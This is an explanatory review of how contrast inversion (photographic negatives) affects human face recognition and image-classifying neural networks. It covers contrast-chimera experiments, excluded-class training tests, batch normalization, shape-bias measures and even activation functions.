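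Liu, Collin and colleagues, in *Lighting direction affects recognition of untextured faces in photographic positive and negative*, tested how lighting affects the recognition of laser-scanned faces without markings. People matched regular images better than negatives when the light came from 60 degrees above, but matched negatives better when it came from below. This fits the shading explanation, since the negative of a face lit from below looks more as if the light came from above.

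In 1996, Kemp and colleagues tested the effects of brightness and hue separately, much like the hue and lightness controls described above for networks. According to Vuong and colleagues' summary, faces in colour photographs became harder to recognise when their brightness was reversed and their hues were kept, but not when their hues were reversed and their brightness was kept. Kemp and colleagues attributed the difficulty to shading, because people do not use hue to judge shape from shading.

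Vuong and colleagues point out that reversing brightness also affects pigmentation. Dark eyebrows become light and pale skin becomes dark, whether or not the hues change. The experiment therefore shows that brightness matters more than hue, but it does not separate the effects of shading and pigmentation.

Experiments with computer-generated faces can separate the effects of pigmentation and shape, but the results conflict. In *Is pigmentation important for face recognition?*, Russell, Sinha and colleagues (2006) found that negatives impaired matching only when the faces differed in pigmentation. When faces differed only in shape, people matched negatives about as well as regular images. Vuong and colleagues found that negatives also impaired performance with uniform faces, though less than with pigmented ones. Jeon and colleagues also found an impairment for faces without any markings. Pigmentation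 probably accounts for much of the difficulty, but some can remain without it.

Familiarity may explain some of the disagreement. Bruce and Langton had earlier found that people recognised unpigmented faces equally well in either polarity. Vuong and colleagues note that those participants already knew the people shown, and may have known the shapes of their faces well enough to compensate.

Average brightness does not seem to be a major cause. An ordinary negative can have a different average brightness from the regular image, and screens add a further difference because the light they emit is not proportional to the stored pixel value. According to Vuong and colleagues, Liu's team also made negatives with the same average brightness as the regular faces and got similar results.

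### Light and dark around the eyes

In 2009, Gilad, Meng and Sinha proposed a more specific explanation in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding*. Under most lighting, the eye region is darker than the forehead and cheeks. If people's memory of faces includes this "ordinal" relationship (which region is darker, not by how much), a negative will conflict with it even though the shapes are unchanged.

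Liu-Shuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization*, examined 700 photographs of people from seven ethnic origins. The eye region was darker than the cheek in all but a few images, even though skin tone, lighting, pose and expression varied widely.

To test their explanation, Gilad and colleagues created "contrast chimeras", which are negative faces with the eye region restored to normal. The rest of each face still had reversed shading and pigmentation. If that reversal were the main problem, restoring the small eye region should help only a little. The researchers divided 15 people into three groups and asked each group to name celebrities from a different version of the photographs. The percentages count only faces that a person could name from the regular photograph.

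| Version | Faces recognised |
|---|---|
| Complete negative | 54.35% |
| Normal eyes on a blank head shape | 13.37% |
| Contrast chimera | 92.32% |

People rarely recognised a face from the eyes alone, so the eyes alone do not explain how well they recognised the chimeras. Two independent chances to recognise each face, one from the negative and one from the normal eyes, do not easily explain it either, because people would then recognise only about 60% of the faces (1 − 0.4565 × 0.8663 = 0.60). The normal eyes apparently helped people use the rest of the negative.

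A second experiment with ten people focused on faces that each person could name in the regular version but not in the negative. They named about 70% of these from the chimeras and about 27% from the eyes alone. Everyone saw the chimeras after the negatives and the eyes, so earlier exposure could have helped them name the chimeras. But this cannot explain the results of the first experiment, in which each group saw only one of the three altered versions before the regular photographs.

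Restoring the mouth instead of the eyes had little effect. Nine other people recognised 66.7% of complete negatives and 71.0% of faces with a normal mouth, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gilad and colleagues also measured activity in a brain area that responds strongly to faces. It responded similarly to chimeras and regular faces, but more weakly to complete negatives.

Sormaz, Andrews and Young repeated the test in 2013 with 32 famous faces and more regions (*Contrast Negation and the Importance of the Eye Region for Holistic Representations*). A different group of eight people viewed each version, and the restored region was always a rectangle of the same size.

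| Region restored | Faces recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Forehead | 50.6% |
| Eyes | 75.7% |
| Nose | 49.0% |
| Mouth | 56.6% |

Only the eyes produced a significant improvement. The effect was smaller than in the original experiment, perhaps because the rectangle's sharp borders interfered with recognition. Gilad and colleagues had blended their borders.

Sormaz and colleagues also tested whether removing the misleading eyes from a negative was enough to help people recognise it. Covering the eyes with grey did not help, and people recognised only 34.9% of these faces. They recognised 41.9% from the rectangular eye region alone, far more than in the original experiment, probably because the rectangle included more of the face. If people used these two parts independently, they would recognise about 62% of faces, but they recognised 72.4% of Sormaz and colleagues' chimeras. This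 suggests that the eyes and the rest of the face interact, but the evidence is weaker than in the original experiment.

A more direct test changed only where the eyes appeared. People recognised 71.5% of faces in ordinary chimeras, which had the normal eye region in its usual place on the negative face, and 52.9% when the eye region was next to the face. Both versions contained the same information, so people must have combined it more successfully when it formed a face.

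The last experiment used eyes from other photographs.

| Eye region in the negative face | Faces recognised |
|---|---|
| Negative, from the same photograph | 45.5% |
| Normal, from the same photograph | 81.0% |
| Normal, from another photograph of the same person | 71.7% |
| Normal, from a different person | 39.9% |

Another person's eyes also roughly restore the usual contrast between dark eyes and lighter surroundings, but they did not help, so correct polarity around the eyes is not enough to restore recognition. It may still be necessary, because the wrong person's eyes also add misleading information about identity, which could cancel the benefit. The chimera experiments are strong evidence that the eyes matter, but they do not show that the order of light and dark is the only reason.

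The chimera results also don't rule out the other explanations. A normal eye region has normal pigmentation and shading too, so the chimera restores a little of everything that inversion changes. Gilad and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are compatible and that reversed shading or pigmentation could cause the small remaining loss.

Dumont, Roux-Sibilon and Goffaux (2024), in *Horizontal face information is the main gateway to the shape and surface*, examined which parts of the pattern matter. They filtered photographs of actors to keep only structure in a narrow range of directions, and 21 people judged whether pairs showed the same actor. Inversion impaired these judgements most when the images kept mainly horizontal structure. The light forehead, dark eyes and lighter cheeks form horizontal bands across the face, so this result fits the eye explanation. The researchers interpret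 it more broadly, as evidence that horizontal structure carries information about the surface of the face.

Gilad and colleagues also suggest why negation impairs recognition of objects less than recognition of faces. A car's windows can be lighter or darker than its body, so a useful memory of cars should record that the two differ in brightness, but not which is lighter. Such a memory would work equally well for negatives. Faces nearly always have the same order of light and dark, so a memory of faces has less need to leave that order out.

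The same reasoning would explain why Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi's networks coped with negative images of house numbers, which occur in both polarities, but not with negative MNIST digits. People may likewise struggle with negative faces because they see faces almost entirely in one polarity. This analogy is untested, because nobody has raised people on faces of both polarities, and the brain may also have innate preferences for face-like patterns.

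Liu-Shuang and colleagues found that negatives make it harder even to detect a face, without having to identify the person. They showed 12 images per second, every eighth of which was a face, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A response that repeated 1.5 times per second, the rate at which faces appeared, indicated that the brain distinguished faces from the other images. One group of 15 people saw regular images and another saw negatives, at contrasts from almost zero to full strength. Negatives needed about twice as much contrast as regular images to produce this response, and about three times as much to bring it to its maximum.

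They inverted each image around its average brightness, as in the control proposed earlier for networks. Changing the polarity is therefore enough to disrupt people's processing of faces, even when the average brightness stays the same.

### People and networks on the same faces

In *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) compared people and networks on a task that is difficult for both. People tested at Vanderbilt University identified ten celebrities from altered photographs, as did AlexNet and VGG19, two convolutional networks trained on the FaceScrub collection of faces. Some photographs were blurred, and others were Mooney images, in which every pixel is either black or white. The network figures are averages of the two networks.

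| Images | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, negative | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, negative | 53.1% | 18.0% |

Inverting the blurred faces made people much less accurate, and networks even more so. People's error rate rose from 2.9% to 30.2%, and the networks' rose from 3.3% to 75.8%. People therefore kept 72% of their original accuracy, and the networks kept 25%. People had kept about 99% of their accuracy on negative traffic signs.

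The results for two-tone faces confirm what Phillips found about greys. Even without greys, inversion lowered people's accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with 27 for the blurred faces. The networks had lost most of their accuracy on the two-tone images even before inversion, while people could still identify about three in four of those faces. Reversed polarity is therefore only one of several changes that reduce networks' accuracy more than people's.

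This comparison is fairer than the traffic-sign experiment in one way, because people also find its faces difficult to recognise in negative. But the participants presumably knew the celebrities from films and television, which show a face moving under many kinds of light, while the networks learned from still photographs. Zhao and colleagues also do not report in their conference abstract how many people took part or whether the participants had a list of the ten names. With such a list, guessing would score 10%, and a person who recognised only some features could rule out some of the names.

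People and networks can be similarly accurate on regular images and still recognise faces in different ways. Jeon and colleagues also tested VGG-Face, a network trained to identify people from photographs. It scored 98.95% on face photographs but only 57% when choosing between a human and a monkey face without markings, where guessing would score 50%. Their human participants scored 91%. That test combined regular and reversed contrast with several kinds of lighting, so the result does not measure the effect of inversion alone. It suggests that the network relied heavily on the surface detail in photographs, while people could recognise the faces from shape and shading. A network that depends on surface detail should also have trouble with negatives, since inversion reverses the light and dark parts of that detail.

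## Can a network learn from examples to ignore inversion?

A convolutional network can learn to classify negatives about as well as regular images if it trains on both. It can also classify negatives of a class it has seen only in regular images, if training includes enough negatives of other classes. In one experiment, however, removing batch normalization lowered accuracy on such negatives from 97.7% to 0%. Networks also transfer invariances poorly to classes with only a few training images.

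### Training on negatives alone

The most direct remedy for poor accuracy on negatives is to train on them. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues did this in two ways. They trained some networks from scratch on negatives, but these performed poorly on regular images, as described earlier. They also fine-tuned networks that had already learned regular images, continuing their training on negatives.

Fine-tuning on negatives alone carries a similar risk. The network starts with high accuracy on regular images, but networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Keeping regular images in the training set avoids it.

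Hosseini and colleagues accepted that a network can learn any particular transformation by training on it. They objected that training data cannot cover every change a network may encounter in use, and that varied data is expensive to collect for applications such as driverless cars. This objection is more serious if a network must be trained on negatives of every class than if it can learn from some classes and generalize to the rest.

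### Three networks with the same regular accuracy

The same group studied this question in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used a network with six convolutional layers and, unless stated otherwise, batch normalization. They first trained it in three ways, changing only the images and labels.

| Training images | MNIST regular | MNIST negative | CIFAR-10 regular | CIFAR-10 negative |
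|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Regular and negative, correct labels | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Regular and negative, shifted labels for negatives | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

In the last row, each negative carried the label of the next class, and the negative of a 9 had the label 0. A regular 3 kept the label 3 but its negative had the label 4, so the network could not get the labels right from shape alone. It still learned the rule and gave 99.5% of negative test digits their shifted label. The network could therefore recognise negative digits, and the 0% reflects the labels it was trained on.

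Training on both regular and negative images with correct labels did not reduce accuracy on regular MNIST images, and reduced it by only 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. A network of this size evidently has enough capacity to learn both versions.

The CIFAR-10 network trained with shifted labels also had to distinguish negatives from ordinary photographs. It gave 75.7% of the negatives their shifted label and 4.2% their original one, so about 80% received one of the two labels that fit the object. The network trained with correct labels achieved 78.5%, so the two networks seem to have recognised the objects about equally often. The one with shifted labels seems to have got the polarity wrong about one time in twenty. Inversion barely changes the average brightness of CIFAR-10, so this network probably relied on other signs of a negative, such as unnatural colours.

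On MNIST, regular accuracy was identical in all three cases, so it gave no warning of how the network would classify negatives.

### Leaving out one class

In the excluded-class test, the Washington group trained networks on all the regular images and on the negatives of nine classes, then tested them on negatives of the tenth. They excluded each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the accuracies. The table compares these averages with the accuracies of networks trained only on regular images. BN stands for batch normalization.

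| Network | Regular only, without BN | Regular only, with BN | Nine classes of negatives, without BN | Nine classes of negatives, with BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, CNN | 12.2% | 28.3% | 0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 21.4% | 38.7% | 15.6% | 75.8% |

With batch normalization, the CNNs did far better on negatives of a class whose negatives they had never seen. Without it, the added negatives made them worse. MLPs fell to 0% with or without it. Two common ways of limiting overfitting, L2 regularization (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which switches off random units during training), slowed and stabilised training but did not affect generalisation to the unseen negatives.

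The network was less invariant to inversion on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The excluded-class test used negatives of training images, and the network labelled all the regular training images correctly, so full invariance would have given an accuracy of 100%. Its 75.8% on CIFAR-10 should therefore be compared with 100%, rather than with its usual 79.7% on regular test images. By this standard, it lost about 24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and only 2.3 on MNIST.

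The group also trained an MNIST network on negatives of the digits 0 to 8 and examined its internal signals for a 9. The second convolutional layer already produced similar outputs for the regular 9 and its negative, unlike in the network trained only on regular digits. The early layers had apparently learned to discard polarity, even for a digit whose negatives were not in the training data.

The variety of the negatives matters as well as their number. With 10,000 negatives in total, the group got higher accuracy on the remaining classes when the negatives came from eight digits than when they came from four. But if the test covered all the remaining classes, it included two digits in the first case and six in the second, so some of the difference may be due to which digits were tested.

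### Why accuracy can fall to zero

The CNN without batch normalization scored 0%, far below the chance level of 10%, so it must have learned something that counted against the correct answer. It may have learned that a white background rules out the excluded digit. If that digit is 9, no training image with a white background has the label 9, so this rule fits the training set perfectly, as does ignoring the background.

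The loss function favours the second rule wherever the network can detect the background. Suppose that the score for class k includes a term cₖ that the network adds only when the background is white. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to this term is

Σ(pₖ − yₖ)

where the sum runs over the training negatives, pₖ is the probability that the network gives class k, and yₖ is 1 for images labelled k and 0 for all others. For the excluded class, yₖ is always 0. The sum is then always positive, and each training step on the full set lowers cₖ. For any other class, negatives with that label push the term back up.

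For example, suppose that the shape of a negative 9 contributes 5 to the score for "9" and 2 to the score for "4". If c₉ has fallen to −4, the score for "9" is only 1 and the network classifies the image as "4". Regular nines are unaffected because their background is black, so training does not correct the mistake.

This argument is based on the loss function, and the group did not test it directly. But a similar effect occurs with position. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) describes a network trained on handwritten characters, with only some of the classes appearing in the upper-right quadrant. The network learned to recognise each class only where it had appeared during training. Position had become evidence about the class, as polarity can in the excluded-class test.

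*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) reports a test similar to the excluded-class test, but with rotation instead of inversion. Perin and Deny trained networks on MNIST digits at eight angles but left out the upright version of one digit. An MLP, a CNN and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, all did much worse on the missing version than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help, but adding more angles did.

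Their explanation uses a theory of extremely wide networks, in which training amounts to predicting an image's label from its similarity to the training images. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, with evenly spaced versions of one image from each, the error on a single missing version is

ε = λₘ⁻¹ / mean(λ⁻¹)

Here the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between images, and λₘ is the one for the pattern that alternates between the two classes. An error above 1 means the prediction has the wrong sign and therefore the wrong class.

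Inversion gives each image only two versions. If a is the similarity between images of different classes and b is the similarity between an image and its own negative, the eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b. The last is λₘ.

| Similarity between classes, a | Similarity to own negative, b | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.95 | Wrong |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | Right |

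The example assumes, for simplicity, that an image is equally similar to both versions of the other class. Raw MNIST pixels are a harder case. If every pixel were pure black or white, a digit would differ from its own negative at all 784 pixels. Ink covers about 13% of an average digit image, so two average negative digits would differ at no more than about 204 pixels. By pixel similarity, an average negative 9 is therefore closer to an average negative 4 than to an average regular 9.

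The theory predicts that networks will fail the excluded-class test, which fits the results for the MLPs and the CNNs without batch normalization but not the score of 97.7%. Perin and Deny allow for such exceptions because their theory assumes that a network's measure of similarity stays fixed during training, whereas a network that learns new features can change it. If its early layers produce similar outputs for a digit and its negative, b rises and the network's prediction becomes correct. The similar second-layer outputs for the two versions of the 9 suggest that this happened in the successful MNIST network.

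### What batch normalization might contribute

The Washington group attribute the benefit of batch normalization to covariate shift, a difference between the distributions of training and test inputs. They suggest that batch normalization helps the network cope with the shift from regular images to negatives by stabilising each layer's inputs during training.

This explanation is incomplete. After training, batch normalization usually applies the same stored mean and standard deviation to every image. This is a fixed rescaling that the network's other weights and biases could also perform. A similar network without batch normalization could therefore compute the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights that training finds. The exception would be if the group recalculated the mean for each batch of test images, which would remove part of the change in brightness when a batch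 contained only negatives. The group does not report which method it used.

One possible benefit during training follows from the earlier formula for a first-layer filter, whose response changes from z on a regular patch to Σw + 2b − z on the negative, where b is again the bias. In a batch that contains equal numbers of regular images and their negatives, the mean response is Σw/2 + b. Subtracting this mean gives

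- regular patch: z − Σw/2 − b
- negative patch: −(z − Σw/2 − b)

A filter's centred responses to a patch and its negative are exact opposites, even if the filter's weights do not sum to zero. A pair of opposite filters followed by ReLU would then produce the same two outputs for both patches, in swapped order, as long as the learned shifts were equal. The next layer could ignore polarity by giving both outputs the same weight. A network without batch normalization could achieve the same effect, but it would have to learn the necessary biases during training.

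In the excluded-class test, 9/19 of the training images, or about 47%, are negatives, so the two polarities are nearly balanced. Whether this symmetry helped is conjecture. Batch normalization does not remove polarity, since the output of later layers can still depend on which filter of a pair responded. It was also not sufficient for the MLPs, which scored 0% with or without it.

### From letters to digits

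The Washington group next tested whether a network could learn about inversion from one dataset and apply it to another. They trained a network on regular and negative letters from notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many fonts, but only on regular digits from MNIST. It correctly labelled 99.8% of the negatives of the MNIST training images, compared with 29.1% when trained without the letters.

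The result was the same whether the letters had ten labels of their own or shared the digits' labels (A, for instance, had the same label as 0). With shared labels, every label appeared on some negatives, so a white background was not evidence against any label. With separate labels, all the negatives were letters, so the rule "a white background means a letter" would have fitted the training data perfectly, but the network did not learn this rule. Leaving some labels out of the negatives therefore makes a score of 0% possible but not inevitable.

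Including only 10 to 100 negative letters in the training data lowered accuracy on negative digits from 28.3% to 0%, while including 10,000 regular and negative letters raised it to 99%. The researchers conclude that a network learns to classify by shape only when it has enough pairs of regular and negative images. This is probably because treating a few white images as special cases is easier than changing the early filters. With thousands of negative letters to classify, filters that work for both polarities become more useful.

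A network can also learn to ignore inversion before it learns the classes it is tested on. In another experiment, the group trained a network on regular and negative letters for 100 epochs, then on regular digits alone for another 100. The network labelled 95.4% of negative digits correctly, so it had largely kept the invariance through the second stage. Even before it trained on digits, its outputs for a digit and its negative were similar, as measured by KL divergence.

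A control experiment makes this result more convincing. The group repeated the procedure with the same letters but gave the negatives shifted labels during the first 100 epochs. Accuracy on negative digits then ended at about 30%, no better than when training started from random weights. The network had seen just as many negatives, so the improvement depended on labeling each negative as the same letter as its regular version.

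Training on random images and their negatives did not help a network recognise negative digits. The group gave each pixel a random brightness, labelled the resulting images at random, and trained a network on these, their negatives and regular digits. It labelled about 30% of negative digits correctly. In the reverse test, a network trained on regular and negative letters, along with random images, labelled only 10% of the negatives of the random images correctly, which is the chance level. The group conclude that CNNs can fit any set of images but generalise only from those with structure.

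Part of the reason may be that random images have no polarity to ignore. They contain no strokes or background, and their negatives look like any other random noise. The experiment shows that negatives of arbitrary images are not enough, but not which kinds of structure are necessary.

### Classes with few examples

Less encouragingly, Zhou and colleagues found that networks are less invariant on small classes. They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images so that class sizes ranged from 5 to 4,828 training images. They then altered every image at random in one of three ways: rotating it, thickening or thinning the strokes, or replacing the black background with a shade between 0 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 255.

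The gap between large and small classes appeared with all three alterations. Showing the small classes more often late in training narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also made datasets in which every class had only five original images, and larger classes just had more altered copies of them. The pattern remained, so the number of alterations seen within a class seems to matter more than the number of different characters.

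The background result is especially relevant because the change is much milder than inversion. A background of 100 is still darker than a white stroke, so polarity never reverses. One of the networks was a simple CNN with batch normalization, so batch normalization does not guarantee transfer.

Several differences could reconcile these findings with the 97.7% on MNIST:

- **Concentration in a few classes.** The class sizes follow a rule in which the second-largest class is a quarter of the size of the largest, the third-largest a ninth, and so on. The four largest classes therefore supply about 87% of the 7,864 images. A network in the excluded-class test saw thousands of negatives from each of nine classes.
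- **Familiarity with the class itself.** The excluded MNIST digit had thousands of regular training images. About 18 of the 49 Kuzushiji classes had only five images each, too few to learn the character well in any form.
- **Pairs.** The Washington group included both versions of the same image with the same label. Zhou and colleagues altered each image only once, so the network rarely had a direct comparison.
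- **Measurement.** Zhou and colleagues measured invariance by KL divergence, not by accuracy.

The 2018 results also fit the idea that the concentration of the data matters. Negatives from eight digits helped more than the same number from four, and a very small number of negative letters lowered accuracy. Together, the experiments suggest that transfer requires many examples of the change, spread over many classes, and enough regular images of the class that should benefit. No experiment has yet varied all three factors separately for inversion.

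*Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports that networks trained on transformed views of as few as 50 objects from 10 classes became invariant to those transformations on new classes. The test was to match objects, so the networks did not need to have learned labels for the new classes. With five alternatives to choose from, they were about 90% accurate for every transformation except a change of viewpoint, for which they were about 70% accurate. The networks generally had to train on a transformation to become invariant to it, but training on changes of contrast carried over to changes of brightness, and vice versa.

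Generated images can also help a network with transfer. Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator to learn the alterations present in a dataset without class labels, then used it to make altered copies of images from small classes. On a version of GTSRB with very unequal classes, this raised accuracy from 64.45% to 75.19%, with every class counting equally. The generator changed the lighting, colours and backgrounds of both common and rare signs. The classifier could therefore use these variations once it had examples of them in each class, though it had not transferred them well by itself.

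### House numbers in both polarities

Some training sets, such as the SVHN house numbers, already contain both polarities. This is why, when Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on SVHN without inverting any images, its accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 92.92% on negatives.

Inverting the test images still raised the error rate from 5.49% to 7.08%, a relative increase of about 29%. According to Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi, dark digits on light backgrounds are much more common in the training set than light digits on dark ones, so inversion turns many test images into the rarer type. If this explains the increase, a network can do well on negatives without training on equal numbers of both polarities, but an imbalance still raises the error rate. The figures come from one network on one dataset, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

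SVHN does not test transfer between classes, because digits of every class presumably occur in both polarities. Training on SVHN is closer to how the 2018 network was trained, on regular and negative digits with correct labels. SVHN is useful because its mix of polarities arose naturally.

Automatic searches for augmentations suggest that even more inversion can be useful for house numbers. *Population Based Augmentation* reports that the schedule found for SVHN applied inversion with high probability throughout training. This agrees with the earlier search by Cubuk and colleagues. Inverted copies may help by balancing the numbers of light-on-dark and dark-on-light digits, though neither search tested this explanation.

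### Do networks only memorise?

In March 2017, Hosseini and Poovendran suggested that networks may only memorise their inputs. They cited evidence that a network has enough capacity to store an entire training set, and that its outputs change smoothly around each training image. If so, a network could classify ordinary test images, most of which lie near some training images, by matching them to those images. Matching would not be enough for a negative, which is far from every training image.

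The excluded-class test contradicts this account for CNNs with batch normalization. If the network had compared a negative 9 with stored images pixel by pixel, it would nearly always have been wrong, because the closest images would have been negatives of other digits, but it was right 97.7% of the time. The network with shifted labels is also hard to explain as a store of images, because it correctly applied an arbitrary rule combining shape and polarity to 99.5% of new digits.

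A network can only memorise the labels of random images. Unlike the letter shapes it learned, these memorised labels did not carry over to the images' negatives, even though the same network had trained on both regular and negative letters.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. A network trained only on light digits can rely on their lightness, and nothing in its training data shows that lightness is irrelevant. MLPs and CNNs without batch normalization went further and used polarity as evidence against the excluded class. This is generalisation from the training data, but with a rule that people would not choose.

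### Do networks lack a shape bias?

In psychology, shape bias is people's tendency to extend the name of a new object to others of the same shape, even if they differ in size, colour or texture. Earlier researchers tested networks for this bias with triples of images: an object, a second object of the same shape and a third of the same colour. They found a shape bias, but its strength varied greatly with the networks' starting weights. These tests used only 150 and 90 images, and the Washington group proposed accuracy on negatives as a measure that works on a much larger scale.

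They conclude that CNNs do not have a shape bias by design but can learn one. Their three MNIST networks support the first part in a limited sense, since high accuracy on regular images did not require high accuracy on negatives. But the term "shape bias" is misleading for MNIST. All the regular digits are light on dark, and neither colour nor texture distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so a network with 99.5% accuracy on regular images must be using shape. Its low accuracy on negatives means that its representation of a shape includes which side of each edge is lighter.

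Kuo's sign-flipping experiment supports the same conclusion, since the later layers could classify negative digits once the first layer's signs were flipped. For MNIST, "lacks invariance to polarity" describes the network more accurately than "lacks shape bias".

On colour photographs, low accuracy on negatives could also come from reliance on colour. High accuracy would not prove that a network uses shape, because inversion preserves the layout of textures as well as the outlines of objects. A network that recognised a cat by its fur pattern, whether or not light and dark were swapped, could do well on negatives without using the cat's outline.

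### Tests of shape against texture

Most recent research on shape bias uses a different test, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. They used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a bear with the surface of a clock. If a network answers "bear", it has followed the shape, and if it answers "clock", it has followed the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the usual formula:

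shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where the two numbers count the answers that match the shape and the texture. On this cue-conflict test, an ordinary ResNet-50 follows the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

Negatives do not set shape against texture, so the two tests can give opposite results. Two imaginary networks illustrate the difference.

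| What the network uses | Accuracy on negatives | Shape bias on the cue-conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines, including their polarity | Low | High |
| Textures, ignoring polarity | High | Low |

Researchers now also dispute what the cue-conflict test measures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the test's images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. The textures also contain pieces of outlines. In the original human experiment, people answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. In *Visual Anagrams*, removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised images did, which supports the concern about the background.

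Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut each image into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. The larger pieces preserve local details but break up the overall shape, while the smaller ones disrupt local shape too. Twenty people and several networks classified the images into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

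| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which could explain some of the loss.

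A network that depends on local shape can still fail on negatives, because it can depend on the polarity of local edges as well as their position. None of these alterations reverses polarity, so even CLIP's close match to people does not indicate how well it would classify negatives.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects to the shape-bias formula itself. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that identifies 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at textures, even if it has become no better at shapes. Accuracy on negatives avoids this particular problem because it is not a ratio of two kinds of answer.

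Kim and colleagues replaced the mixed images with 6,000 that isolate either shape or texture. For each kind, they averaged 1/r, where r is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its classes, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores 1/2. Among 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those that scored higher on either shape or texture tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that good classifiers use both.

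The measured effect of adversarial training depends heavily on the test. Kim and colleagues found that it significantly increased networks' preference for shape on the cue-conflict images but had no significant effect on the researchers' own images. In the March 2017 experiments by Hosseini and Poovendran, it improved accuracy on negative traffic signs, but the networks still misclassified most of them.

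## Can invariance to inversion be built into the network?

A small change to the first layer can make a network give exactly the same output for an image and its negative, even if it never trains on negatives. On MNIST, one such change raised accuracy on negatives from 11.36% to 99.48%. But the network can then no longer tell an image from its negative when the difference matters. On colour photographs, similar changes lowered accuracy on regular images by about half a percentage point in one study and by up to eight points in another.

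### An even activation function

Under the right conditions, a first-layer filter that gives the response z on a patch gives −z on the patch's negative. ReLU passes only the positive response. An even function σ, such as z² or |z|, gives the same output for both, because σ(−z) = σ(z). If an even function replaces ReLU after the first layer, the second layer receives the same input from an image and its negative. All later layers then compute the same results, whatever their weights, so they need no changes.

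Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi designed an even function called EvenPowLin. In the version they tested, of order 2,

σ(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ 1

σ(z) = |z| − 1/2 if |z| > 1

Responses of 0.7 and −0.7 both become 0.245, and responses of 1.8 and −1.8 both become 1.3. The function is a straight line for large responses because the slope of z² keeps growing and can make the training steps too large.

The invariance is exact only if inverting the image changes the response from z to −z. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the response to the negative is Σw + 2b − z, and training does not normally make Σw + 2b equal zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, where each pixel is u = 2x − 1, the response to the negative is 2b − z, so removing the bias b gives −z for any weights. The table shows this for the filter (+1, +1) and the patch (0.2, 0.9), which becomes (−0.6, 0.8) after rescaling.

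| Pixel scale | Bias | Response to patch | Response to negative | After EvenPowLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.600 and 0.405 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.245 and 0.045 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

Batch normalization between the filter and the even function can also break the symmetry, because its shift acts like a bias. Zero padding preserves the symmetry on the new scale, where zero is mid-grey and therefore its own negative.

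Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi put EvenPowLin after the first layer of ResNet-18, kept ReLU everywhere else and trained only on regular images. They used MNIST and a grey version of the SVHN house numbers.

| Dataset | First activation function | Regular accuracy | Negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 99.52% | 11.36% |
| MNIST | EvenPowLin | 99.48% | 99.48% |
| SVHN, grey | ReLU | 94.51% | 92.92% |
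| SVHN, grey | EvenPowLin | 94.12% | 94.12% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, where the new function lowered accuracy on regular images by 0.04 percentage points for MNIST and 0.39 for SVHN. The text instead gives 99.48% for ReLU on regular MNIST digits and 94.51% for EvenPowLin on SVHN, which would mean that the new function did not lower accuracy. The researchers do not say whether the first layer had a bias or batch normalization, but the identical accuracies on regular and negative images suggest that neither broke the symmetry.

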